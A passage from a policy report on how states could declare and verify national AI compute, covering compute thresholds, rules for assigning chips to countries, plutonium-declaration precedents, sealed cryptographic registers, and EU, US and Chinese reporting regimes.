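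Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because it can add a lot of capability for comparatively little compute. DeepSeek built R1, which reasons at length before it answers, by further training V3, and the rounded totals suggest that this added perhaps a third to the FLOP count. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) finds that a model can need very little extra training to benefit from longer reasoning, relative to the gain in performance. It also notes that reinforcement learning is easier to spread over several sites because machines need to exchange parameter updates less often.

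A developer can also get better answers from the same model during inference, by letting it reason for longer or by generating many answers and choosing the best. This extra computation does not add to the training count. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews existing rules with compute thresholds and finds that none attaches an obligation to inference. It also cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who list other ways to build a highly capable model below a threshold, such as fine-tuning a smaller model and reusing parts of existing ones.

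Counting rules can deal with some of these methods. The Commission includes the compute behind any parameters that a developer reuses, so starting from parts of an old model doesn't reset the count. But in distillation, where a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "parent", it excludes the compute used to train the parent. A student that took 10^24 FLOP to train would be declared at about 10^24, even if its parent took 10^26. The parent would have its own entry in a country's list of runs only if that country had trained it.

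Defenders of thresholds mostly accept that FLOP is an imperfect measure but argue that the alternatives are worse. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, points out that compute is easy to calculate and that, with a given design and training method, a developer who uses less of it generally gets a weaker model. This is a good argument against developers who try to cheat using current methods, but it doesn't address the better methods that may come later. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. They therefore set their compute limits low, to leave a margin for better algorithms. *Beyond Training* argues that thresholds are still useful for a first screening of models that might be highly capable, but that they don't govern what happens after training.

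The objection that training compute is an unreliable guide to a model's capabilities seems strong against any rule that treats models below a fixed amount of compute as safe. It is weaker against a duty to declare, because a run of 10^25 FLOP occupies the same chips for the same time however capable the resulting model is. Other states can combine the declaration with test results and their own intelligence reports, and they can lower the reporting threshold when smaller runs start to matter.

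The growth of inference is a bigger problem for declarations. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* cites a reported ratio of about 1 to 4 between training and inference compute and predicts that inference's share will grow. If a country used its chips in that proportion, even a complete list of training runs would account for only about a fifth of its compute. To know how a rival uses its compute, states would need at least one more figure each year, the chip-hours used for inference.

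## Assigning compute to a state and choosing how much location detail to give

An AI chip can be located in one country, owned by a company from a second and used by a customer from a third. An agreement must specify which of the three states declares the chip. It must also specify how precisely states report the locations of their chips, because exact addresses would help both inspectors and attackers.

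### One data centre under three rules

Suppose an American company owns a data centre with 100,000 H100s in a Gulf state. It rents 70,000 of them to an Indian AI developer and uses the other 30,000 itself.

| Rule | Gulf state declares | United States declares | India declares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 100,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Ownership | 0 | 100,000 | 0 |
| Use | 0 | 30,000 | 70,000 |

The three declarations add up to 100,000 if all three states follow the same rule. If the Gulf state counts by location, the United States by ownership and India by use, the total is 270,000. If the Gulf state counts by ownership and the other two by location, no state declares the data centre.

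Compute can also go undeclared when a state stays outside the agreement. If only the United States and India join, a location rule leaves out the whole data centre. If only the Gulf state and the United States join, a use rule leaves out the 70,000 rented chips.

Assigning compute to the state where it is located is the easiest rule to enforce, because the host government can send officials into the data center. But location reveals little about who benefits from the chips. An Indian developer could train a frontier model in the Gulf while India truthfully declared no compute.

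Assigning compute by ownership is harder when the owner is a local subsidiary, a leasing company or a joint venture. The agreement would need a rule for tracing each owner to a parent company, and another for splitting a joint venture's chips between partners from different countries.

A use rule comes closest to what a rival wants to know, but rentals change quickly. If the Indian developer rents its 70,000 chips for three months, India's figure is 70,000 if counted on a date during the rental, zero if counted on any other date, and 17,500 if averaged over the year. The developer may also be working for someone else, and the data centre's owner might not know this.

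### The US rule of November 2026

The United States recently had to decide when compute outside China counts as Chinese. Since 2023 its export rules had barred sales of advanced AI chips for companies headquartered in China, even if the chips went to another country. Those companies could apparently still rent the same chips abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top importers of AI chips while data centres in the region served Chinese customers. The law firm WilmerHale's briefing *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier advice from the US export-control agency that providing computing capacity was a service outside its rules.

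The Bureau of Industry and Security changed course on 19 November 2026, when its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The same applies if a company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places.

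"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s or 200 GB300s. The threshold applies to the combined capacity of linked data centres, so an operator can't stay below it by spreading one customer's work over several linked sites.

The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. A data centre that starts to serve such a customer above the threshold needs a licence. One that was already doing so has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or it will face future export restrictions. Systems that only recommend products or content to consumers are exempt.

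To apply the rule, exporters must find out who is behind a data centre's customers. If the data centre can't or won't tell them, the agency presumes that the exporters knew of the prohibited use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule also covers customers from other countries who train models for Chinese companies or supply models to them. If the Indian developer in the example were training a model for a Chinese firm, its 70,000 H100s would be about 92 times the threshold.

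Another part of the rule depends on location. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the agency sees a high risk of diversion. The agency exempts companies headquartered in the United States if they meet reporting requirements. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies, but the agency's summary names only the first five countries.

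The United States therefore combines location, company nationality and use in a single rule. It had earlier planned to rely more on location. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) describes a Biden-era regulation that would have capped the combined TPP of chips in countries such as India, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, excluding chips belonging to specially authorised operators. The United States never enforced the regulation and has now formally rescinded it.

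The preamble to the new rule, quoted by Holland & Knight, also says that chips are "for" a Chinese company if that company is the exclusive or primary remote user, with more than 50% of the data centre's compute. A treaty that borrowed this test would assign all 100,000 chips in the Gulf data centre to India, whose developer uses 70% of them. If the owner rented the data centre in equal parts to firms from three countries, the test would assign it to none of those countries. Splitting the chips in proportion to use is fairer, but it needs better records.

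The American rule could make declarations less accurate. The United States evidently cares who uses chips abroad, so it would probably want China to report the computing power its companies rent in countries such as Malaysia. But the agency maintains that its 2023 rule already covered data centres whose main user is a Chinese company, and it urges companies that broke the rule to report themselves. A truthful Chinese figure could therefore expose the data centres' owners to American penalties, which would give the owners good reason to keep such customers out of their records.

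### How the plutonium guidelines count foreign-owned stocks

The same question of ownership arises with plutonium, because one country's plutonium is often stored in another country. Reprocessing plants separate plutonium from used reactor fuel, and states can use it in new fuel or weapons. In 1997 nine states, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on guidelines under which each publishes an annual statement of its civil plutonium. According to Hansard (1998), the record of the British Parliament, a minister described the nine states as an informal group that wanted to improve transparency and public confidence.

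The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, circulates the statements under the document number INFCIRC/549. The IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Concerning Their Policies* (1998) contains the guidelines and a one-page form, which gives national totals and names no sites. States round to the nearest 100 kilograms, report smaller amounts only as "less than 50 kilograms" when they fall below that level, and put the previous year's figures in brackets. The next table shows the form with the American figures for the end of 2022, taken from the IAEA's *Communication Received from the United States of America Concerning its Policies* (2023).

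| Line | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| In product stores at reprocessing plants | 0 |
| In the course of manufacture | under 0.05 |
| In fuel or other finished products | 4.6 |
| Held elsewhere | 44.6 |
| Note: foreign-owned, included above | 0 |
| Note: held in other countries, not included above | 0 |
| Note: in international shipment, included above | 0 |

The four categories give little detail about the American stock, since 91% of it is listed as "held elsewhere". Most of that material is believed to be in weapon components, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026), a summary by independent experts. A form for AI chips would need narrower categories, or a limit on how much a state may list as "held elsewhere".

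The main lines count plutonium by where it is stored, and the notes give adjustments for who owns it. The adjustment is large for Japan, which stores most of its plutonium in Europe. The figures below, for the end of 2024, are from the International Panel on Fissile Materials.

| Country | Tonnes in the country | Tonnes owned |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 140.9 | 116.8 |
| France | 113.7 | 99.25 |
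| Japan | 8.6 | 44.4 |

Adding the 44.4 tonnes of plutonium that Japan owns to the British and French stocks would count 35.8 tonnes twice. The notes also let readers check one state's figures against another's. Japan reports that 21.7 tonnes of its plutonium are in the United Kingdom and 14.1 are in France. Those two countries report holding 24.1 and 14.45 tonnes for foreign owners, which is consistent with Japan's figures. This check is impossible when a state omits the note, as Germany does for plutonium it holds abroad.

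The same form would work for the data centre in the Gulf, with extra lines for use, because computing power, unlike plutonium, can be used over the internet.

| Line | Gulf state | United States | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in the country | 100,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Of these, foreign-owned | 100,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Of these, used by foreign companies | 100,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Chips owned abroad | 0 | 100,000 | 0 |
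| Chips used abroad | 0 | 30,000 | 70,000 |

Only the first line counts towards national totals, so nothing is counted twice. The 100,000 chips that the Gulf state reports as used by foreign companies should match the combined number that the United States (30,000) and India (70,000) report using abroad. If India reported only 40,000, both governments would know to ask about the 30,000-chip difference. This seems the best arrangement for most agreements, though the lines on use will always be less reliable than the first.

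### Which states kept reporting

China first reported separated civil plutonium for the end of 2010, when it had 13.8 kilograms, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Countries*. By the end of 2016 it had 40.9 kilograms. The guidelines would have let China write "less than 50 kg", so its figure was more precise than required. The IAEA's *Communication Received from China Concerning its Policies Regarding the Management of Plutonium* (2017) shows that China sent its statement for 2016 in September 2017. By 2 March 2026 it had not submitted a statement for any of the eight years after 2016.

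The United States also skipped a year, filing nothing for 2023 but resuming with 2024. The guidelines are statements of national policy that each government sent to the IAEA, so they set no penalty for either country.

States can also keep publishing figures but give less detail. Japan's Atomic Energy Commission used to list the country's plutonium by facility and process. Starting with the figures for the end of 2022, it has combined the holdings of the two main organisations, as Matsukubo notes in *Reference Material*.

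A binding treaty offers only partial protection. Under New START, the United States and Russia exchanged data on their strategic nuclear weapons and published aggregate numbers. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. The last exchanged totals were for September 2022, according to a working paper published by the United Nations (2025). The United States issued its own figures once more, for March 2023, and then stopped too.

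Even so, the plutonium statements have lasted more than 25 years and still cover most of the group. Together they reported about 379 tonnes for the end of 2024, about 232 of them outside IAEA or European safeguards. Without the statements, outsiders would have only estimates for much of this material. The gap in China's reporting is a concern for a compute declaration, because China would be one of the two most important parties. An agreement should at least define a missing statement as a breach.

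### How much location detail to give

A state could give its figures at five levels of detail, from a single number to a list of addresses.

| Level of detail | What others can check | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| One national figure | Whether the total fits estimates of chip ownership | The country's rank |
| Civil and military subtotals | Whether the military share is growing | The rough scale of military AI |
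| Regions | Whether each region has the buildings and power for its chips | Where capacity is concentrated |
| Size bands | Whether the number of large sites matches what is visible from outside | How few sites hold most of the capacity |
| Sites with coordinates | Each site separately, including by visit | A target list and each operator's capacity |

Size bands can reveal a false declaration even when other governments have no addresses. The hypothetical country used earlier to compare thresholds, which has 2 million H100-equivalents, would report four sites of 200,000, 30 sites of 20,000, and so on. If another government found a fifth site in the largest band, it would know the declaration was wrong, which it could not learn from the national total alone.

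The same table would show an attacker that four sites hold 40% of the country's computing power, which would help in planning sabotage or a missile strike. Leaving out the sites' addresses adds little protection, because campuses with 100,000 chips are easy to find anyway. A 300-chip military laboratory is much harder to find, so its government loses more by declaring its address.

Regional figures can reveal the capacity of individual sites. If a province has one data centre, the provincial total is that data centre's capacity. A company that learns how many chips a competitor runs in a province, and that the number has doubled in a year, can also guess when the competitor's next model is due. Statistical offices usually deal with this by merging small groups, and a declaration could do the same by combining any region or band that has fewer than three operators with another. The risk grows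 when states break down the figures in several ways at once, because an entry such as "military, over 100,000 chips, northern region" probably describes a single building.

Coordinates are the only level of location detail that lets inspectors choose a site and go there. They also show spies which buildings to watch and whose staff to recruit. An agreement that relies on inspections can hardly work without them, but the public doesn't need to see them. States could exchange site lists in confidence and publish only totals. For a first declaration without inspections, a good compromise would be national counts of each chip model and a national breakdown of sites by size band, which would allow some real checks while keeping addresses secret.

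### Classified compute

Armed forces and intelligence agencies will resist declaring even a subtotal. Suppose 150,000 of the invented country's 2 million H100-equivalents are at classified sites. The government can leave them out and declare 1.85 million, include them in the total of 2 million without saying so, or report them on a separate line.

The plutonium guidelines exclude military material until a government designates it as no longer required for defence. China and Russia said they would publish figures only after such material had been transferred to peaceful uses. The International Panel on Fissile Materials estimates that China has 2.9 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium, give or take 0.6. That is about 70 times the civil stock China last declared, so its statements covered a little over 1% of its separated plutonium.

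This exclusion would work even worse for chips. A ministry that took over civil data centres with 500,000 chips and classified them would cut the declared total from 1.85 million to 1.35 million without moving any chips. A data centre can also switch from military to civil work within minutes, whereas plutonium in a warhead has to be removed and processed before a reactor can use it.

Including classified chips in the total closes this loophole without revealing how many there are. But other states that add up the sites they know about will reach 1.85 million chips, and they can't tell whether the remaining 150,000 are classified, invented or a mistake. A government could use that 7.5% margin to overstate its stock or to move chips to undisclosed sites.

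Reporting classified compute on a separate line reduces the doubt, but it also lets a rival see that compute rise from 150,000 to 300,000 in a year, which the government wants to hide. Rounding to the nearest 50,000 would obscure small changes. The line would have to cover classified sites rather than military work, because armies also rent ordinary commercial capacity that nobody could reliably separate out.

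For an agreement about overall capacity, it is probably best to include classified chips in the total without listing them separately. An agreement that limits military AI needs a separate line for them. In both cases, the government could record the details of each classified site in a sealed register, which would commit it to those details without revealing them.

### How a sealed register works

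The idea comes from nuclear diplomacy. In *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*, Glaser and Philippe (2017) looked for a way to encourage early declarations from states reluctant to reveal their warhead inventories. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) gives a fuller design and applies it to North Korea. The United States wanted a complete list of nuclear sites at the start of negotiations, but North Korea feared that the list would serve as a target list if the talks collapsed. Under the proposal, North Korea would commit to the whole list at the start and reveal it piece by piece.

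The method relies on a hash function, a public formula that turns any text into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. Changing one digit of the text changes the whole hash. Nobody can feasibly work back from a hash to the text, or find two texts with the same hash. A country with four data centres would use the method as follows.

1. The state writes an entry for each site, with its location, chip models and numbers, and adds a long random number.
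2. It hashes each entry.
3. It joins the hashes of sites 1 and 2 and hashes the pair. It does the same for sites 3 and 4.
4. It joins these two results and hashes them again, which gives the top hash.
5. It publishes the top hash, typically 256 bits or 64 characters long, and keeps everything else.
6. To reveal site 4 later, it hands over the entry for site 4, the hash of site 3 and the combined hash of sites 1 and 2.
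7. The other side repeats the calculation. If the result is the published top hash, the entry for site 4 has not changed since the start.

The other side learns nothing about sites 1 to 3. Without the random numbers, a rival who knew a site's address and chip model could work out how many chips it held by hashing every possible number from one to a million and seeing which result matched.

Each entry can also be revealed in layers. Philippe and colleagues would let a state reveal a site's type and location first and its inventory only shortly before an inspection. Each entry in their scheme also includes a second random number from the inspectors, which proves that the state wrote the entry after receiving the number.

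Philippe and colleagues lay a grid over the whole country, because a list of sites can't show whether one is missing. The grid points are one minute of latitude and longitude apart, the precision of coordinates in existing arms-control agreements. For North Korea this gives 151,200 points, each about a mile from the next. Every point has an entry that either describes a site or states that there is none. Philippe and colleagues expected only 100 to 200 real sites, and outsiders can't tell the empty entries from the others.

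If another state suspects a hidden site, it names the coordinates, and the declaring state opens the entry for that point. If the site is listed, the two sides schedule an inspection. If the entry is empty, the declaring state has to let inspectors in at once to show that nothing forbidden is there. Philippe and colleagues argue that this risk of exposure gives the state a reason to list every site from the start.

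The design has practical limits. A state that names coordinates reveals what its intelligence services know. The agreement would also need a quota on how many coordinates a state may name, because otherwise the state could search the whole grid and obtain the target list. Finally, a state can refuse to open an entry. If relations break down, the other side may be left with a 64-character hash it cannot read.

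The plan for North Korea also assumes that the state agrees not to move items between sites. Chips do move, and a compute register would go out of date with every delivery, so the state would have to seal a new version each period. Philippe and colleagues suggest including the hash of the previous version in each new one, so that nobody can rewrite the history. Because someone may break a hash function in future, as happened with SHA-1, they also suggest that each side can propose a function it trusts. The register can combine these functions so that it stays secure as long as at least one of them is unbroken.

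Sealing the addresses of large civil data centres would achieve little. It makes more sense to seal chip models and numbers, and the locations of small and classified sites. A state could therefore openly list the locations of its largest civil campuses and seal the rest.

### Proving that hidden figures add up

A government that publishes a national total and a sealed register should be able to show that the two agree. It can do this with Pedersen commitments, because commitments to two numbers can be combined into a commitment to their sum. Ordinary hashes don't work here, since the hashes of two numbers have no useful relation to the hash of their sum. The following example uses small numbers.

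The country from the first register has three known campuses and, let us say, a defence laboratory with 20,000 chips. It counts in units of 10,000 chips and picks a secret random number for each site. For each site it then calculates:

commitment = remainder of (4^chips × 25^random number) ÷ 83

| Site | Chips (in 10,000s) | Random number | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern campus | 20 | 5 | 36 |
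| Port campus | 7 | 12 | 64 |
| University centre | 3 | 8 | 10 |
| Defence laboratory | 2 | 10 | 27 |
| Sum | 32 | 35 | |

The state publishes the four commitments, the total of 32 (320,000 chips) and the sum of the random numbers, 35. It keeps the individual chip numbers and random numbers secret. Anyone can now multiply the commitments and compare the remainder with the one that the published sums give:

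36 × 64 × 10 × 27 = 622,080, which leaves a remainder of 78 when divided by 83

4^32 × 25^35 also leaves a remainder of 78 when divided by 83

The two agree because multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents. The hidden figures therefore add up to 32, and no outsider has learned how many chips the defence laboratory has. With numbers this small, a cheat could easily find other figures that gave the same commitments. A real system would use numbers hundreds of digits long, which make such a search hopeless.

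Checking only the sum would let a state understate its total. In this example the exponents repeat in a cycle of 41, so an entry of 36 has the same effect as minus 5. A state could invent a fifth site with 36 units and reduce its total by 50,000 chips. To rule this out, the state would have to prove that every entry lies between zero and some plausible maximum. It can do so with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) combines commitments with such proofs to show that a state respects treaty limits while keeping its warhead data confidential.

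The state could also hide the number of sites by publishing a commitment for every point on the grid, most of them commitments to zero. A grid over the mainland United States would have about 5 million points. Computing that many ordinary hashes takes little work, but it would take much more if each point needed its own proof.

The mathematics only compares the state's figures with one another, so it cannot show whether they match the actual chips. Suppose that, as in the first example, the university centre has only 20,000 chips and an unlisted warehouse holds 50,000. The country has 360,000 chips, but the proof for 320,000 still works. Inspectors who opened the university's entry and visited the site would find fewer chips than declared. They would find the warehouse only if someone suspected it and named its coordinates. The state would then have to open an entry that says the place is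 empty, and either let the inspectors in or explain why not.

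## Collecting the figures and keeping them current

Companies own most AI chips, so a government needs information from them before it can declare a national total. Companies report their chips on forms, and officials combine the forms into one figure. Officials have to work quickly because the stock of chips keeps growing.

### From the data centre to the treaty body

Chips can be counted twice within a country as well as between states, because a chip's owner, the company renting it and the company running the building may all report it. For example, OpenAI rents its capacity from other firms, in 2026 mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. If OpenAI and its suppliers all reported those chips, the government would count them twice. If a supplier leased its building, the landlord might report them a third time.

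The owner is the best choice for the main return, because it has invoices and asset lists showing what it bought. A host that only rents out space may not know what is in its customers' racks, but it can report who the customers are and how much electricity each one draws. The tenant can report what it uses. If all three quote the same reference number for the site, officials can compare the forms, count only the owner's figure, and ask questions when the others are inconsistent with it.

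A few owners would account for most of the total. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the AI compute that Epoch AI could trace at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

The next table shows the arithmetic for the invented country with 2 million H100-equivalents, assuming that sites of 1,000 or more have to report.

| Step | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Sum of all returns | 2,270,000 |
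| Minus chips that both an owner and a tenant reported | −550,000 |
| Minus chips that domestic companies own abroad | −80,000 |
| Plus estimate for 20 sites that did not reply | +60,000 |
| Plus estimate for sites too small to report | +300,000 |
| National total | 2,000,000 |

Estimates make up 360,000 of the total, or 18%. The declaration should show them on a separate line, because otherwise a state could use its estimates to hide a build-up or fake one. For a site that doesn't reply, officials can take its last return and scale it up by the growth of similar sites, or estimate its computing power from its electricity contract. Repeating the old figure would understate a site that is still expanding.

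Each state needs a law that lets officials demand the figures, punish false ones and pass the results abroad. A senior officer of each company should sign its return, so that a named person is answerable for it. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a useful precedent at the national level. It requires every member state to designate a national authority to deal with the treaty's secretariat, and the head of a similar authority for compute could sign the national declaration. That authority would also need access to military sites, or at least a signed figure from the defence ministry, since an energy or trade regulator rarely has any power over them.

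### What the European Union collects

The EU already runs a reporting system of this kind, though its purpose is to save energy. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), every data centre with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment must report by 15 May each year on the previous calendar year. At about a kilowatt per chip, the threshold is roughly 500 H100s.

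Under the EU regulation, data centre operators report each site separately, even if they run several in one country. They give the owner's name, the municipality, the floor area, the power demand of the computing equipment and the energy the site used. They also report the capacity of servers and storage, but not the number or model of AI chips. The Commission sees every report, and each member state sees those from its own territory. Both must keep the reports confidential and publish only national and EU totals. An agreement that required an itemised register would therefore need a new legal basis in Europe, whereas one that required only totals could follow the existing pattern.

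Only about 770 data centres reported in the first round, some 36% of the estimated 2,000 or more that should have, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*. The Green Web Foundation, which compiles its own data on the sector, pointed out that reporting was a legal obligation. The share of sites that reported is a poor guide to the share of capacity covered, because the largest operators may have been more or less likely to respond than others. The Commission's first technical report, *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU*, shows the gap openly by comparing the number of data centres that reported in each country with an estimate of how many there are.

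Governments were partly responsible for the failure. By the end of January 2025, more than four months after the first deadline, most countries had not finished reporting for 2023, according to the Uptime Institute's *Remaining EED reporting deficiencies need immediate attention* (2025). Twenty-one had not passed the national laws that reporting required. Three had not named a representative, so operators there could not file.

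A board member of the industry association EUDCA said it was unclear whether a data centre that rents out space would be liable if its customers withheld their figures. The regulation lets these hosts collect data from customers through an anonymous internal system. In the first two rounds, it also let hosts without figures on server and storage capacity estimate how much of their floor area the return covered. A compute declaration could avoid much of this difficulty by requiring the chips' owners to report.

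The second round covered 2024, and the Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) reports that confidentiality concerns compromised it. The Netherlands was the first member state to publish its data. The Commission is now extending the system with a mandatory rating and label for data centres. It published a revised draft on 2 July 2026, according to Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres*, and a spokesperson told Agence Europe that month to expect adoption "in the coming weeks".

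### The American rules of 2023

The United States came close to collecting much of the information needed for a compute declaration. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that developed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or that acquired or possessed a large computing cluster. Companies had to state each cluster's location and total computing power. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government require information from industry for national defence.

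The order counted a cluster as large if it could perform 10^20 operations per second in a single data centre. It accepted integer or floating-point operations and did not specify how many bits each used, so the threshold was equivalent to about 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic or 50,000 in 8-bit. On either reading, it would cover only four sites in the invented country, which together hold 40% of the country's capacity.

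After a pilot survey, the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule in September 2024. It would have required companies to report every quarter on their qualifying training runs and clusters, including those planned for the next six months. President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, before the rule was final, and no general duty to report domestic clusters seems to have replaced it. A state that signs an agreement on compute should therefore put the reporting duty in a statute, which a new president cannot revoke by order.

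The US government has shown more interest in computing power abroad than at home. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes a leaked draft rule that would have sorted foreign buyers by how much computing power they wanted. Buyers who wanted more than 1,000 GB300s would have had to disclose what the data centre was for and who would rent its capacity. The administration withdrew the draft on 13 March 2026. Had it taken effect, American officials might have known more about new clusters in countries such as Malaysia than about new clusters in the United States.

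### China's national totals

China publishes a national figure several times a year. Officials call it "intelligent computing power", meaning capacity suited to AI, and measure it in EFLOPS (10^18 FLOP/s). The total at the end of June 2026 was 2,185 EFLOPS in 16-bit floating-point arithmetic, up 177% in a year, according to Xinhua (2026). The other figures below come from Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025), Xinhua's *China home to over 6,000 AI firms in 2025* (2026) and Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026), all quoting the industry ministry. The last column shows each total divided by the H100's 16-bit rate, on the assumption that every figure in the series is also for 16-bit arithmetic.

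| Date | EFLOPS | Growth since previous row | Million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of June 2025 | 788 | | 0.8 |
| End of 2025 | 1,590 | 102% | 1.6 |
| End of March 2026 | 1,882 | 18% | 1.9 |
| End of June 2026 | 2,185 | 16% | 2.2 |

The latest figure is close to the earlier rough estimate of a little over 2 million, which was based on public data on chip sales and clusters. This is mildly reassuring, but the match could be a coincidence because the two figures differ in date, coverage and number format. If Chinese operators had reported sparse rates, the true total would be closer to 1.1 million.

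The doubling of capacity in the second half of 2025 also needs an explanation, since growth in the next six months was only 37%. Companies may have switched on several large data centres at once, or the ministry may have started counting sites it had previously left out. Countries should therefore flag changes in coverage and method, as well as in threshold, in their declarations.

Two agencies can also report different figures. An unsigned post, *China's Intelligent Computing Capacity Reaches 2.45 Million PFLOPS*, attributes a figure of 2,450 EFLOPS for July 2026 to China's National Data Bureau. If the post is accurate, the bureau's figure is 12% above the industry ministry's figure for the end of June, and that gap seems too large to be one month's growth at the recent pace. An agreement should make one authority responsible for the official number.

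China is also preparing to count its computing capacity in more detail. *算力互联互通行动计划*, a government plan for connecting computing resources, calls for building national, regional and industry platforms by 2026 to collect identifiers for public computing capacity. Local officials already visit some of the sites. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织开展 2026 年度工业节能监察工作的通知* (2026) orders energy inspections that include computing facilities with more than 800 standard racks, or about 2 megawatts at the usual 2.5 kilowatts per rack. Inspectors could in principle use the same visit to check the chip figures a site has reported.

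The Chinese figures show that a government can publish a single total quickly. The ministry announced the totals for the end of 2025 and the end of March 2026 about three weeks after each date. In September 2026, people were still arguing about the quality of Europe's figures for 2024, 20 months after the year ended. However, the Chinese total is much simpler than Europe's figures, and its quick publication is not evidence that it is accurate.

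### How quickly a figure goes out of date

Suppose the stock of compute doubles every T months. If it is S today, it was S × 2^(−t/T) a total of t months ago. The share of today's stock that a figure of that age misses is therefore:

missing share = 1 − 2^(−t/T)

Estimates of the doubling time, T, have risen slightly. Epoch AI earlier found that total capacity had grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, which means it doubled every 7 months. It estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, which gives a doubling time of 7.6 months. The latest annual growth figure in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, from Li, is a factor of 2.6, which gives 8.7 months.

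In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that new capacity, the amount that chipmakers add each quarter, was doubling every 9 months. The total stock can grow faster or slower than the additions for a while, but if the additions keep doubling every 9 months, the stock will eventually do the same. Nine months is therefore a sensible round value for T at the end of 2026. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

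| Age of figure | Missing share if T = 7 months | Missing share if T = 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 9% | 7% |
| 3 months | 26% | 21% |
| 6 months | 45% | 37% |
| 12 months | 70% | 60% |
| 20 months | 86% | 79% |

With a doubling time T of 9 months, a country that has 2 million H100-equivalents today had about 800,000 a year ago. A rival that relied on the year-old figure would underestimate the current total by more than half, even if the country had reported honestly.

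The value of T is somewhat uncertain. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips, though it expects retirements to matter little because most of the stock is new. Computing power also grows at different speeds in different countries. China's official total doubled every 8 months over the year to June 2026, but at the pace of the last six months of that period, doubling would take 13 months.

The formula also assumes smooth growth, but a real national stock grows in jumps. One campus with 200,000 H100s would add 10% to the invented country's total within weeks of opening. The formula is useful for choosing how often states should report on average, but not for finding out whether a rival has just opened a campus.

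### A common date

States have to report for the same date. If two countries have identical stocks but one reports for the end of June and the other for the end of December, the second will appear to have 59% more compute when the doubling time T is 9 months. A common date also prevents double counting of chips that cross a border. If the exporter counts on 28 March and the importer on 5 April, a shipment that leaves on 30 March and arrives on 3 April appears in both totals. If both count on 31 March, it appears in neither, and a separate line for chips in transit can record it.

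The end of a calendar quarter seems the natural choice, although some companies, such as Nvidia, will have to adjust because their financial quarters do not match the calendar.

States should declare their compute as of a single day, not as an average over a period. The EU regulation tells operators whose installed power changed during the year to report a weighted average. That makes sense for calculating energy efficiency, but it hides growth. If a stock doubles every 9 months, its average over a year is 65% of its level on the last day. A state that declared the average would understate its compute by about a third without breaking any rule.

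### Yearly, half-yearly or every 90 days

A figure's age depends on both the interval between reports and the time allowed for submitting them. If states have 30 days after the year ends to submit a yearly figure, it is one month old when it arrives and 13 months old just before the next one replaces it. Under the EU's deadline of 15 May for the previous year, it would be four and a half months old when it arrives and sixteen and a half months old just before it is replaced.

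The next table compares three reporting cycles, assuming that T is 9 months and the submission deadline is 30 days after the reporting date. It uses the 134 sites in the invented country that have at least 1,000 H100-equivalents. The last column is based on a hypothetical company that switches on 100,000 H100s the day after the reporting date and trains one model on them until the next report reveals the cluster. The training uses 16-bit arithmetic and runs at 40% of the maximum speed.

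| Cycle | Site returns a year | Greatest age of latest figure | Missing share at that age | Training done before the report arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 134 | 13 months | 63% | 1.35 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Half-yearly | 268 | 7 months | 42% | 7.3 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Every 90 days | 536 | 4 months | 27% | 4.1 × 10^26 FLOP |

The cluster would pass 10^27 FLOP, the limit in the two licensing plans, after nearly ten months. A half-yearly report would reveal the cluster in time, but a yearly one would not. Scher and colleagues propose a limit of 10^24 FLOP, which the cluster would pass in about seven hours, too soon for any of the three reporting cycles to give warning. Their 90-day register makes sense only because inspectors would already be watching the chips and approving training runs in advance.

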